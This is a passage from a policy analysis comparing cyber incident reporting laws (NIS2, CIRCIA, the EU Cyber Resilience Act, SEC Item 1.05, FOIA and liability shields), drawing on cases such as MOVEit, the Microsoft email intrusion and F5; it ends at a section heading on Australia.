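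The customer needs only a reasonable belief that the attackers came through a supplier, but it may be unable to form one without the supplier's help. The supplier branch also refers to information in the covered entity's own systems, so it is unclear whether it would apply when thieves copy a hospital's payroll from the payroll company's server.

### Making the supplier report, or at least warn

NIS2 covers cloud companies, data centers and managed service providers in their own right. Such a company generally reports only to the authorities of the EU country where it has its main establishment, even if it has customers in others. Where appropriate, it must also tell customers about significant incidents that are likely to affect its service. Its customers may still have to file their own reports, so NIS2 does more to prevent missing reports than duplicate ones.

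The UK bill would extend similar duties to managed service providers, data centers and suppliers designated as critical, according to Shelby (2026). Covered companies would send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7. The government plans to phase in the duties through secondary legislation after the bill becomes law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

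A British supplier would not have to warn customers until it had sent its full report to the regulator. It would then have to take reasonable steps to identify the UK customers the incident was likely to harm, and tell them as soon as reasonably practicable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A supplier could warn them earlier, but a cautious one might wait three days. That seems the wrong order when an attack is still spreading, because a hospital can disconnect its IT provider within minutes of a warning.

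Under a US banking rule that banks and their suppliers have had to follow since May 2022, suppliers report incidents to the banks they serve, not to the government. A company that provides certain services to banks must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has seriously disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The bank then decides whether the incident is serious enough to report to its own regulator, and has 36 hours from that decision to do so. The four-hour threshold is clear, but it covers only disruption, so a payment processor may not have to notify its banks if a thief copies account records without slowing its service.

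A genuine warning that tells customers to change their passwords looks much like a scam. In a survey of 1,000 UK adults, 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine, according to Business Quarter. The survey came from an email company with an interest in the problem and asked about messages in general, not breach notices. The US bank rule also offers a simple remedy by letting each bank name a contact in advance, so the supplier knows whom to call.

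### The email theft that a customer found

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the Microsoft cloud email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge log-in passes that the email service accepted.

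The State Department detected the intrusion on June 15, which Microsoft had not noticed, because the department's security team had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive license. A customer with the basic license could have had the same intruders in its mailboxes and no record of what they read. The following month, Microsoft agreed to give more customers these logs at no extra charge.

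In a 2024 review, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up by the US government to study major incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It criticized Microsoft for charging extra for basic security logs and for its account of the cause. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. By November it had told the board that this was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

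Requiring only Microsoft or only its customers to report would not have worked well here. Microsoft would have had nothing to report until a customer called. Only a few customers could see the intrusion, and none of them could have explained the forged passes or listed the other victims. The State Department already had to report to CISA because it is a federal civilian agency, and Mascellino notes that these agencies are still the only group that must.

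Overlapping duties help most when an attack has few victims. Suppose spies enter three customers of a cloud company, each customer has a 10% chance of noticing, and the company itself has a 50% chance. If only customers must report, the government has a 27% chance of hearing about the attack. If only the supplier must, the chance is 50%, and if both must, it is about 64%. With twenty victims, the customers alone would give an 88% chance, and adding the supplier would raise it only to 94%. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the customers' chances are independent. In the Microsoft case, none of the customers without the expensive logs could see the attack, because they all lacked the same data. Requiring suppliers to provide basic logs could therefore help more than adding another reporting duty.

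### One flaw, 2,773 victims

The MOVEit attacks had the opposite problem, because they had so many victims. MOVEit Transfer is a program that organizations run on their servers to exchange large files. On May 27, 2023, during a US holiday weekend, the criminal group Clop began using an unknown flaw in it to copy whatever files it found. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted 2,773 affected organizations and about 96 million affected people, using breach notices, company filings and Clop's website.

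Many of those organizations had never installed MOVEit. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, lost data on about 769,000 members through PBI Research Services, a contractor that checked which pensioners had died. Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, announced the flaw on May 31, and PBI told CalPERS on June 6. A warning to retirees whose details Clop had stolen had to pass through all three organizations, and each had to work out what had happened before it could warn the next.

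If CIRCIA had covered every victim and each had filed once, CISA would have received as many reports from this one flaw as it expects from all incidents in about nine weeks. Writing them would have taken about 33,000 hours, at the 12 hours per report that FERC assumed for power companies. Progress itself might not have had to report under CISA's approach, because the thieves took files mainly from its customers' servers.

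The duplicates would have had some value. Only the victims knew what Clop had taken from them, and Emsisoft could measure the attack because so many had to publish notices. But officials don't need 2,773 explanations of the same flaw. A better system would collect the technical facts once, from the software's maker or the first victim to understand them, and give the incident a number. Every other victim could cite that number and describe only its own losses. If that took an hour each, total reporting time would fall from 33,000 hours to about 2,800.

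After the Change Healthcare attack in 2024, thousands of US hospitals and doctors each potentially owed notices to the same patients, and health regulators let them delegate the job to Change Healthcare. CIRCIA likewise allows a supplier to file on a customer's behalf, although the customer remains responsible for the report. The customer and supplier may each assume the other has filed, so a delegation should be in writing and the customer should receive a copy of the report.

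### The maker's duty under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for almost any product that contains software and connects to another device or a network, from baby monitors to industrial controllers. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). MOVEit Transfer would fall under the Act because customers install it. Pure cloud services mostly fall under NIS2 instead.

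A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect its product's security. Brombach (2026) explains in *CRA Reporting* that a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is an intruder inserting malicious code into a manufacturer's updates, as happened at SolarWinds.

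| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after awareness | 24 hours after awareness |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notice |

The manufacturer files once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale and, as needed, to the authorities that police product safety. The manufacturer must also tell affected users how to protect themselves.

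The reporting duty applies no matter when a product went on sale and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting it, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. But manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws. The drafters probably had little choice, since nobody could check every router sold in the past twenty years. However, a manufacturer that doesn't investigate customers' complaints will have less to report.

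Article 14 might have helped only a little with MOVEit. On the evening of May 28, a customer called Progress about unusual activity. Progress disclosed the flaw and released a fix on May 31. If the call had made Progress "aware" of an exploited flaw, its early warning would have been due on May 29, two days before the public disclosure. Clop took PBI's files on May 29 and 30, so a fast warning to MOVEit's users might have protected some users. But Progress probably became aware only when its engineers confirmed the flaw, in which case the early warning would have arrived at about the same time as the fix. The duty should help more when a manufacturer is slower or less open than Progress was.

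### Would the reports become a stockpile?

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour reporting duty. They warned that it would give many government bodies access to a running list of unfixed flaws, that criminals might steal the list, and that intelligence agencies might use the flaws for spying. They wanted manufacturers to report flaws only once a fix was available, and they wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack.

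Evidence from China gives their fear some support. Since September 2021, the country has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. A year later, Microsoft suggested that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and it competes with those hackers for the same information, but the mechanism is plausible.

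The EU duty is much narrower than China's. Article 14 covers only flaws that an attacker is already using, while China's rules also cover flaws that nobody has exploited, which are the most useful to a spy. The EU reports also contain little that would help someone write an attack. The early warning can be almost empty, and the fuller notice needs to give only the general nature of the flaw and the attack. The detailed description isn't due until a fix or workaround exists.

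The list should also be short. Google's researchers counted 75 flaws that attackers exploited in 2024 before a fix was available. If manufacturers had reported all 75 and had taken two weeks on average to fix each, the platform would have held about three unfixed flaws at any time. Even ten times as many flaws would mean about 30. Flaws in unsupported products could accumulate, however, because the manufacturers may never release a fix.

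According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform* (2026), a response team may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, under conditions set by a separate EU regulation. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA initially receives only an outline. Delays limit how many people see dangerous details, but they also leave other countries less able to warn their own companies. The platform's own security matters too. The security company AISLE (2026) announced that it had completed an AI-based review of the platform's code before the first reports were due and would keep checking it, but the announcement is the company's own press release and says little about what the review found.

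These safeguards address most of the concern about theft but less of the concern about spying. The final Act did not adopt the ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted, and a skilled agency can learn where to look from even a vague notice that attackers are exploiting a particular firewall. A ban would not hinder defenders, although it would be hard to enforce.

### The first three months of Article 14

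The platform opened just in time. Brombach noted on September 3 that it was not yet available, and Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on September 14 that it was live. Manufacturers can create an account when they file their first report, so they don't need to register in advance. Ireland has an email address for emergencies, but accepts reports there only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The manufacturer must file again on the platform once it is back.

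As of early December 2026, ENISA does not appear to have published any count of reports. A manufacturer that reported a severe incident on the first day would have owed its final report by mid-October, so ENISA may already hold some complete sets of reports. But the Act gives the agency until September 2028 to produce its first analysis of trends. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether manufacturers are reporting at all, or whether response teams are passing warnings on before attackers reach the next victim. A quarterly count of reports, with the typical time from report to fix, would show how large the supposed stockpile is without revealing any flaw.

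## Who should be able to read the reports?

A law can make incident reports public, or it can send them to an agency that keeps them confidential. Public reports let people act for themselves. An investor can sell shares, a patient can watch for fraud, and voters can remove a mayor whose water utility neglected its security. Companies also have more reason to spend on security if they expect an attack to embarrass them. A confidential report can arrive sooner and be more candid, because the company doesn't have to worry about how customers will react or what attackers might learn from it. But the public then depends on the agency to act on what it reads.

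Once CIRCIA takes effect, the hypothetical hospital group would have to make both kinds of report about the same attack.

| Fact about the attack | Public filing for investors | Confidential report to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours without scheduling | If it matters to investors | Yes |
| 120,000 patient records copied | Probably | Yes |
| Likely financial effect | Yes, at least in words | Yes |
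| How the attackers got in | In general terms, if at all | Yes, once known |
| Security defenses in place | No | Yes |
| Address that received the ransom | No | Yes |

### Item 1.05 as a public record

Item 1.05 of the US securities rule is a large experiment in fast public disclosure. A company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the business, within the four-business-day deadline. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

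Few companies file. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 since the rule took effect in December 2023, and 50 had filed voluntarily under Item 8.01, according to a tracker run by the law firm Debevoise (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). That is about 33 companies a year, out of roughly 4,000 listed in the United States. If listed companies had serious incidents at the 5% yearly rate that CISA assumed for CIRCIA, there would be about 200 a year. The comparison is loose because CISA's threshold is lower than materiality, but investors probably learn of only a minority of serious incidents through these filings.

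The mandatory filings seem more informative. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) looked at 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024 and found more detail about affected systems and stolen data in Item 1.05 filings. This may be partly because those incidents were more serious, so there was more to describe.

### When the Attorney General can delay a filing

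A company can postpone its filing if the Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30 days, and then a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. After those 120 days, only the SEC can allow more time.

The Department of Justice (2023) considers the danger of announcing an attack, which may be small even when the attack itself is grave. If the attackers used a flaw that has no fix, other attackers might look for it after the announcement. An announcement could also ruin a planned police operation to seize the attackers' servers. The department expects few such cases, since companies can usually describe an incident in general terms without creating a risk. It can also delay only part of the information, such as the nature of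 the attack but not its date.

The Attorney General has only four business days to act after the company decides that the incident is material. According to Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023), a company must send its request to the FBI at the same time as it makes that decision and state the exact time, including the time zone. The Justice Department therefore advises companies to contact the FBI well before they finish assessing the incident.

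At least two companies have publicly said that they were allowed to delay disclosing an incident to the public. One was AT&T. In April 2024 thieves copied call and text records for nearly all of its mobile customers. The records contained no names, but AT&T (2024) acknowledged that public online tools can often connect a number to a name. The Justice Department approved delays on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T announced the theft on July 12. Senator Charles Grassley asked the company why the public had waited nearly three months to be told.

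The other company was F5, whose equipment manages and protects network traffic for many of the largest US companies. On August 9, 2025, F5 discovered an intruder that it later described as state-backed. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* reports that the stolen files included parts of the source code for F5's main product and details of flaws the company was still fixing. The Justice Department approved the delay on September 12 (F5, 2025). F5 announced the breach on October 15 and released a series of software updates.

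The F5 delay seems justified, because an earlier announcement could have encouraged other attackers to look for the same flaws before customers had a fix. But it also left most customers unaware for weeks of flaws the intruders knew about. The Attorney General was responsible for only about half of that wait. F5 discovered the intruder 34 days before the delay began, so the company presumably took about a month to decide that the incident was material.

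The Justice Department doesn't appear to publish how many delay requests it receives or refuses. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether delays are rare because few companies need them or because the process is too difficult.

### The gang that reported its own victim

In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, broke into MeridianLink, a California company that makes software for banks and other lenders. The gang stole data and demanded money. When MeridianLink didn't pay, ALPHV used the SEC's online complaint form to accuse the company of failing to disclose the attack within four business days, and published screenshots of the complaint on its own website.

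The complaint had no legal basis because companies didn't have to comply with Item 1.05 until December 18. Even then, the four-day deadline would have started only when MeridianLink decided the incident was material. MeridianLink said it had contained the attack and had found no evidence that the intruders reached its main customer systems. The complaint still brought the gang worldwide publicity. A few months later, an ALPHV affiliate carried out the attack on Change Healthcare.

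The case shows that criminals can use a reporting law to pressure a victim. It is a weaker argument against public disclosure in particular, because a gang can threaten to report a victim under any law that punishes concealment, even one that keeps reports confidential. Earlier in 2023, another gang, Ransomed.vc, threatened its victims with fines under GDPR. The threat is also much weaker once the victim has reported, and gangs already publish stolen files on their own websites regardless of SEC rules.

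### The banks' petition

Five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in May 2025. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance* (2025), they argued that public filings conflict with confidential reporting, that the delay process is too narrow, and that companies are confused about when to file. They also cited the MeridianLink case and the risk that filing early would lead to lawsuits and trouble with insurers. They warned that people inside a company may write less candidly about an attack if they expect the company to have to publish the details.

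The associations repeated the request in April 2026. According to SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), financial institutions already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, which are meant to help the government coordinate a defense. A public filing gives agencies less time to warn other companies before the attackers realize they have been detected.

This argument about timing is fairly strong when the attackers are spies, who may destroy evidence or change their methods when they learn they have been discovered. It is weak for ransomware, because a gang that has left a ransom note already expects the victim to know about the attack. The rule also doesn't require technical details, and the Justice Department says in its guidelines that prompt disclosure often benefits public safety and national security as well as investors.

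The associations think investors would still have enough protection without Item 1.05, because companies could disclose incidents under Item 8.01 and must discuss important risks in their regular reports. But Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline. The Supreme Court noted in *Basic v. Levinson* that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose. Without Item 1.05, a company could often say nothing until its next quarterly report.

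Investors can lose money during such a silence. Equifax, which keeps credit records, discovered in July 2017 that attackers had broken in, and announced it six weeks later. The attackers had taken data on about 147 million people. Anyone who bought shares during those six weeks paid a price that didn't reflect the breach, and the shares fell by about 14% the day after the announcement. Jun Ying, an executive who had worked out what had happened, sold nearly $1 million of shares before the announcement, which saved him more than $117,000. He later went to prison for insider trading.

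SIFMA also points out that filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while about 50 cyber filings have used Item 8.01 since the SEC's guidance of May 2024. It takes this shift as evidence that companies don't need a separate item. But the SEC asked companies to make this shift in that guidance. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, most incidents that companies first report voluntarily are never found to be material. The two items now seem to separate serious incidents from others better than they did in early 2024, as the SEC intended.

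Item 1.05 remains in force as of early December 2026. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) called its future uncertain, because both Republican-appointed commissioners had opposed the rule in 2023 and Republican appointees now hold a majority. The SEC has since proposed several cuts to what companies must disclose, most recently in November, on executive pay (SEC (2026)), but it does not appear to have followed the petition with a proposal to repeal Item 1.05.

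### Does public disclosure reduce harm?

Some of the best evidence comes from state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states passed similar laws over the next six years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

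That is a modest effect. Romanosky and his coauthors cite an estimate that breaches caused up to 35% of identity thefts with a known cause. If so, the laws reduced overall identity theft by about 2% at most.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. Complaints are an imperfect measure because people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to notice a theft and complain about it, which would hide some of the benefit. Companies often notify people in every state once one state requires it. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had bought their personal details, then notified more than 100,000 people elsewhere under public pressure. States without a law therefore shared some of the benefit, which makes the laws look less effective. On the other hand, states that passed these laws may have taken other steps against identity theft at the same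 time. The study also can't show how much of the reduction came from people protecting themselves and how much from companies improving their security.

For investors, the most relevant evidence predates Item 1.05. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The researchers attribute the difference to managers withholding the more severe attacks, though investors may instead have been punishing concealment. Their explanation supports a mandatory rule, since a voluntary one would miss many of the incidents that matter most to investors.

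Item 1.05 has produced too few filings to show much about how investors respond. F5's shares fell by more than 10% the day after its announcement, while AT&T's barely moved. If a typical share price moves by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, or about 3.5% over three days, then averaging the three-day changes for all 29 companies would still leave a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. An average fall of 0.7% would be impossible to distinguish from no fall. A small average fall also wouldn't prove that the filings are useless, because investors may learn from a filing that an incident is less serious than they had feared.

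### How a confidential report stays confidential

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, including incident reports that companies have submitted. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. To keep their reports secret, companies that report cyber incidents rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government, and Exemption 3, which covers records that another law specifically protects.

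For decades, many courts applied Exemption 4 narrowly. A company compelled to provide information usually had to show that its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps, and a grocery trade association fought the release. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and has provided it under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would also have required some genuine harm.

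The hospital group could probably use Exemption 4 to protect a description of its defenses, which hospitals normally keep private. But a journalist could argue that the number of canceled appointments isn't commercial information, or that the group no longer treats the theft as private once it has told 120,000 patients. Such disputes can take years; the newspaper made its request in 2011 and lost eight years later.

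CIRCIA avoids most of these arguments by exempting reports from disclosure, which brings them under Exemption 3. An agency doesn't have to decide whether each detail is commercial or whether releasing it would do harm. The exemption applies to state, tribal and local records laws too, because a state official might otherwise have to release a copy from CISA. In the meantime, organizations that report voluntarily can ask for protection under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, as Mascellino notes. California's frontier AI law has a similar exemption from the state's public records act.

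These exemptions protect the report but don't make the attack a secret. The hospital group would still have to notify its patients and the Department of Health and Human Services, which publishes a list of health data breaches that affect 500 or more people. Each entry gives the organization's name, the number of people affected and the general type of breach. A journalist could therefore learn that the attack had happened, but not what the group had told CISA or what CISA had done about it.

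### What secrecy can hide

Advocates of open government object that blanket exemptions can hide neglect as well as protect security. When Congress created the protection for voluntary reports in 2002, Senator Patrick Leahy called it the most severe weakening of FOIA in the law's history. A company that knows nobody outside the government will read its reports can neglect the same weakness for years without embarrassment, and an agency can ignore a warning without anyone finding out.

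In early 2019, for example, NERC sought a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards for the power grid, and the public notice left out the utility's name. Journalists identified it as Duke Energy. Later that year, staff at FERC and NERC proposed naming the utilities that broke the standards while keeping the technical details secret. Utilities objected that the names would help attackers choose targets. In 2020 the staff decided to stop publishing the notices, so the customers who pay for a utility's security now learn less about its failures. These notices were records of violations rather than incident reports, but officials would face the same pressure to withhold incident reports.

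The objection about agencies may be harder to answer. Suppose three hospitals reported attacks through the same IT provider in March, and CISA didn't warn the provider's other customers until May. The reports would be the best proof of the delay, and CIRCIA would keep journalists from getting them. Congress and government auditors could still investigate, but they would need a reason to look. An official panel can publish a frank account of a major attack, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did in 2024 when it criticized Microsoft by name. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during another investigation.

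Deciding each request separately would not work well either. A company can't know what officials will decide in two years, so it would write every report as if the public might read it. Releases that each look harmless may also reveal a weakness when someone combines them.

The usual compromise is to publish anonymized totals, as CISA will have to do every quarter under CIRCIA. Australia's privacy regulator, for example, received 1,113 notices of data breaches in 2024. Its regular reports break such notices down by industry and cause, which doesn't require naming the organizations.

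Totals stop being anonymous when they cover too few incidents. CISA's forecast implies about 250 incidents per sector each quarter. If CISA divided those among ten types of attack and four regions, the average group would contain about six incidents, and in a sector with few companies many groups would contain one or none. A single ransomware attack on a dam in the Northwest would be easy to identify. CISA could publish broad figures every quarter and more detailed ones once a year, when the average group would contain about 25 incidents. It could also withhold any group with fewer than five incidents.

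Patients can't learn from totals, even good ones, that their own hospital has been attacked. A short public record of serious incidents, similar to the list of health data breaches, would help with this. Totals also don't show when one supplier's customers keep having incidents, so an agency could name the supplier once its customers have had time to protect themselves. Agencies could publish figures on their own work too, such as the median time between receiving a report and issuing a warning. These figures would show whether agencies use the reports, without revealing anything about the victims.

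### When attackers get into the agency

The safety of confidential reports depends on the security of the agency that stores them, and a large collection is an attractive target. In January 2024 intruders broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants used to submit information about their security. It had held assessments of the plants' vulnerabilities, their security plans, and personal details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism. The intruders exploited a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device, installed a program that let them send commands to the device, and returned several times over two days.

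CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same devices only days earlier. It had encrypted the information in the system, and it found no evidence that the intruders had stolen data or moved beyond the device. But it couldn't rule out that they had gained access to the information, and it warned the plants and individuals in June, about five months after the intrusion.

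CISA no longer needed some of that information. Companies had submitted it under the chemical security program, whose legal authority had expired in July 2023, six months before the attack. An agency can limit its losses by deleting sensitive details when they are no longer useful. If CISA received reports on 15,800 incidents a year and kept them all for ten years, a thief could find details of 158,000 incidents. If it removed technical details and contact names after two years, the thief would find them for only about 32,000. The remaining information would still be enough to study trends.

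In November 2026 attackers hacked the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of large cash transactions and suspected crimes. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that the bureau took systems offline and extended deadlines for affected institutions but didn't disclose what information the attackers might have seen. A breach of a central reporting system can therefore expose old reports and interrupt new ones at the same time. Agencies need a backup channel, such as a phone line and a separate mailbox, so that victims can still send urgent warnings.

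Confidential reports about listed companies can also be valuable to traders. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and found unpublished earnings announcements, and traders who used them made at least $4.1 million. In the hospital group's calendar, CISA would receive a report on day 13, but investors wouldn't see a filing until day 22. Anyone who got hold of the report in those nine days could sell the group's shares before the public knew about the attack.

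CIRCIA requires CISA to protect reports at least to the government's "moderate" security standard, the middle of three levels. That may be adequate for a single report about a clinic, but it seems low for a collection that describes weaknesses in thousands of power companies, hospitals and water systems, because a thief could compare the reports and choose the easiest targets. Storing company names separately from technical details would make stolen reports less useful. Companies would also have more reason to trust the system if the agency had to tell them within a fixed time when someone might have read their reports without permission.

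## Can a report be used against the organization that files it?

Even a report that never becomes public can harm the company that files it. A regulator who reads it might open an investigation, and a customer's lawyer might ask a court to order the company to hand over its copy. Reporting laws therefore often include a liability shield, which bars lawsuits over the act of reporting or keeps the report out of evidence. Many also include a use limit, which restricts how officials may use the report's contents.

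People often call all of this "liability protection", but a company that reports faces several separate risks. CIRCIA would treat them like this for the hypothetical hospital group:

| Question | Example | Answer under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone sue the group for reporting? | The IT provider objects that the report blames it | No |
| Can anyone use the report as evidence? | A patient's lawyer wants to show a jury the list of missing defenses | No |
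| Does the group lose legal privilege by reporting? | The report repeats confidential advice from its lawyers | No |
| Can a regulator punish the group based on the report alone? | The report reveals a flaw that the group left open for a year | No, with exceptions |
| Does the group escape liability for poor security? | Patients sue over their stolen records | No |

### What CIRCIA protects, and what it doesn't

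The protections are in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. A court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over filing a report that complies with CISA's rule. This protection covers only lawsuits based solely on the filing, so the IT provider could still sue if the group repeated its accusation in a press release. It is probably the least valuable of the protections, because customers usually sue over the attack rather than the report.

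The ban on using the report as evidence matters more. It applies in every court and before every regulator, and it covers discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Drafts and notes have the same protection if the company created them for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Suppose the group's head of security writes a timeline of the attack. Patients' lawyers can't get it if it is only for CISA, but they probably can if it is also meant to brief the board. Read literally, the ban also covers a trial of the attackers. Prosecutors could use the report to find them but would have to prove the case with other evidence, such as the group's logs.

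Legal privilege lets a client keep certain communications with a lawyer out of court. A client who shows a privileged document to an outsider can lose that right, and opponents can then demand the document. Under CIRCIA, a client doesn't lose privilege by giving information to CISA, though this rule covers only information that was already privileged.

The use limit bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information they obtained solely through a company's report to CISA to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. A regulator can still act on the same facts if it learns them from a patient's complaint or its own inspection. Officials may also use reports to help write new cybersecurity rules.

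A company that files one report instead of several can lose some of its protection. Under another exception, a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA may use those reports for enforcement. The limit also covers only information that companies report directly to CISA. If the hospital group filed with another agency instead, under that agency's agreement with CISA, the agency could probably use the report as it would any other.

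### Why a subpoena changes the terms

If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can ask the company for information. The company's answer has the same protections as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director may subpoena the information. According to the U.S. Code, the director may give the subpoenaed information to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who may use it for prosecution or enforcement.

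A company therefore has a good reason to talk before CISA issues a subpoena. But if a hospital stays silent for six months and then answers CISA's first request, its answer gets the same protection as a report filed within 72 hours. Congress could have protected only reports that arrive on time. Companies would then have had a stronger reason to meet the deadline, but less reason to come forward after missing it.

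### Protection for sharing threat intelligence

The 2015 Act protects information sharing rather than incident reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes it as a structure for continual sharing in all directions, which can prevent attacks, whereas companies report under CIRCIA only occasionally and after the event. On day 9, for example, the hospital group could send the address behind the odd log-ins to CISA and to rival hospitals. The 2015 Act would cover the address and any advice on how to block it, but not a general account of what the attackers did to the group.

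Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving such information if the companies followed the Act's procedures, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat. Sharing doesn't waive privilege, and governments can't use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities. The Act also exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange threat intelligence or help each other respond to attacks, though the U.S. Code still forbids them to fix prices or divide up a market. CIRCIA doesn't need this exemption because its reports go to the government, not to competitors.

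### What happened when the protections lapsed

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. The law that ended the government shutdown on November 12 revived it until January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It then lapsed again until February 3 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The February renewal ran until September 30, 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry (Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Another stopgap extended the Act to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On December 8 the House introduced a bill to fund the government through March 19 that would extend the Act again (Matishak, *Major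 cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

The dispute is mostly about online speech, not liability. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal of the law to limit government pressure over online speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The lapse was a rare test of whether companies would share information without the law's protections. A former defense official predicted that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight", according to Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025). The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) reports that about a month later Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said sharing was "holding steady". Andersen was arguing for a ten-year renewal at the time, which gave him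 a reason to report any decline, but he also credited his agency's reputation for the continued sharing.

Michael Centrella, who heads public policy at the security company SecurityScorecard, gave a very different account in CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025). He wrote that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, but attributed the figure only to "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners. Even if the figure is right, the law's expiration may not have caused the drop. The shutdown sent home much of CISA's staff just as the law expired, and government agencies supply most of the indicators in the main automated sharing program. The program's volume had also dropped while the law was in force. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that it had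 fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped sending data.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His reading seems the most plausible. Companies that already shared had contracts and working relationships, and many expected Congress to restore the protections. A six-week lapse can't show what would happen if companies believed the protections were gone for good.

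### Australia limits use without granting immunity

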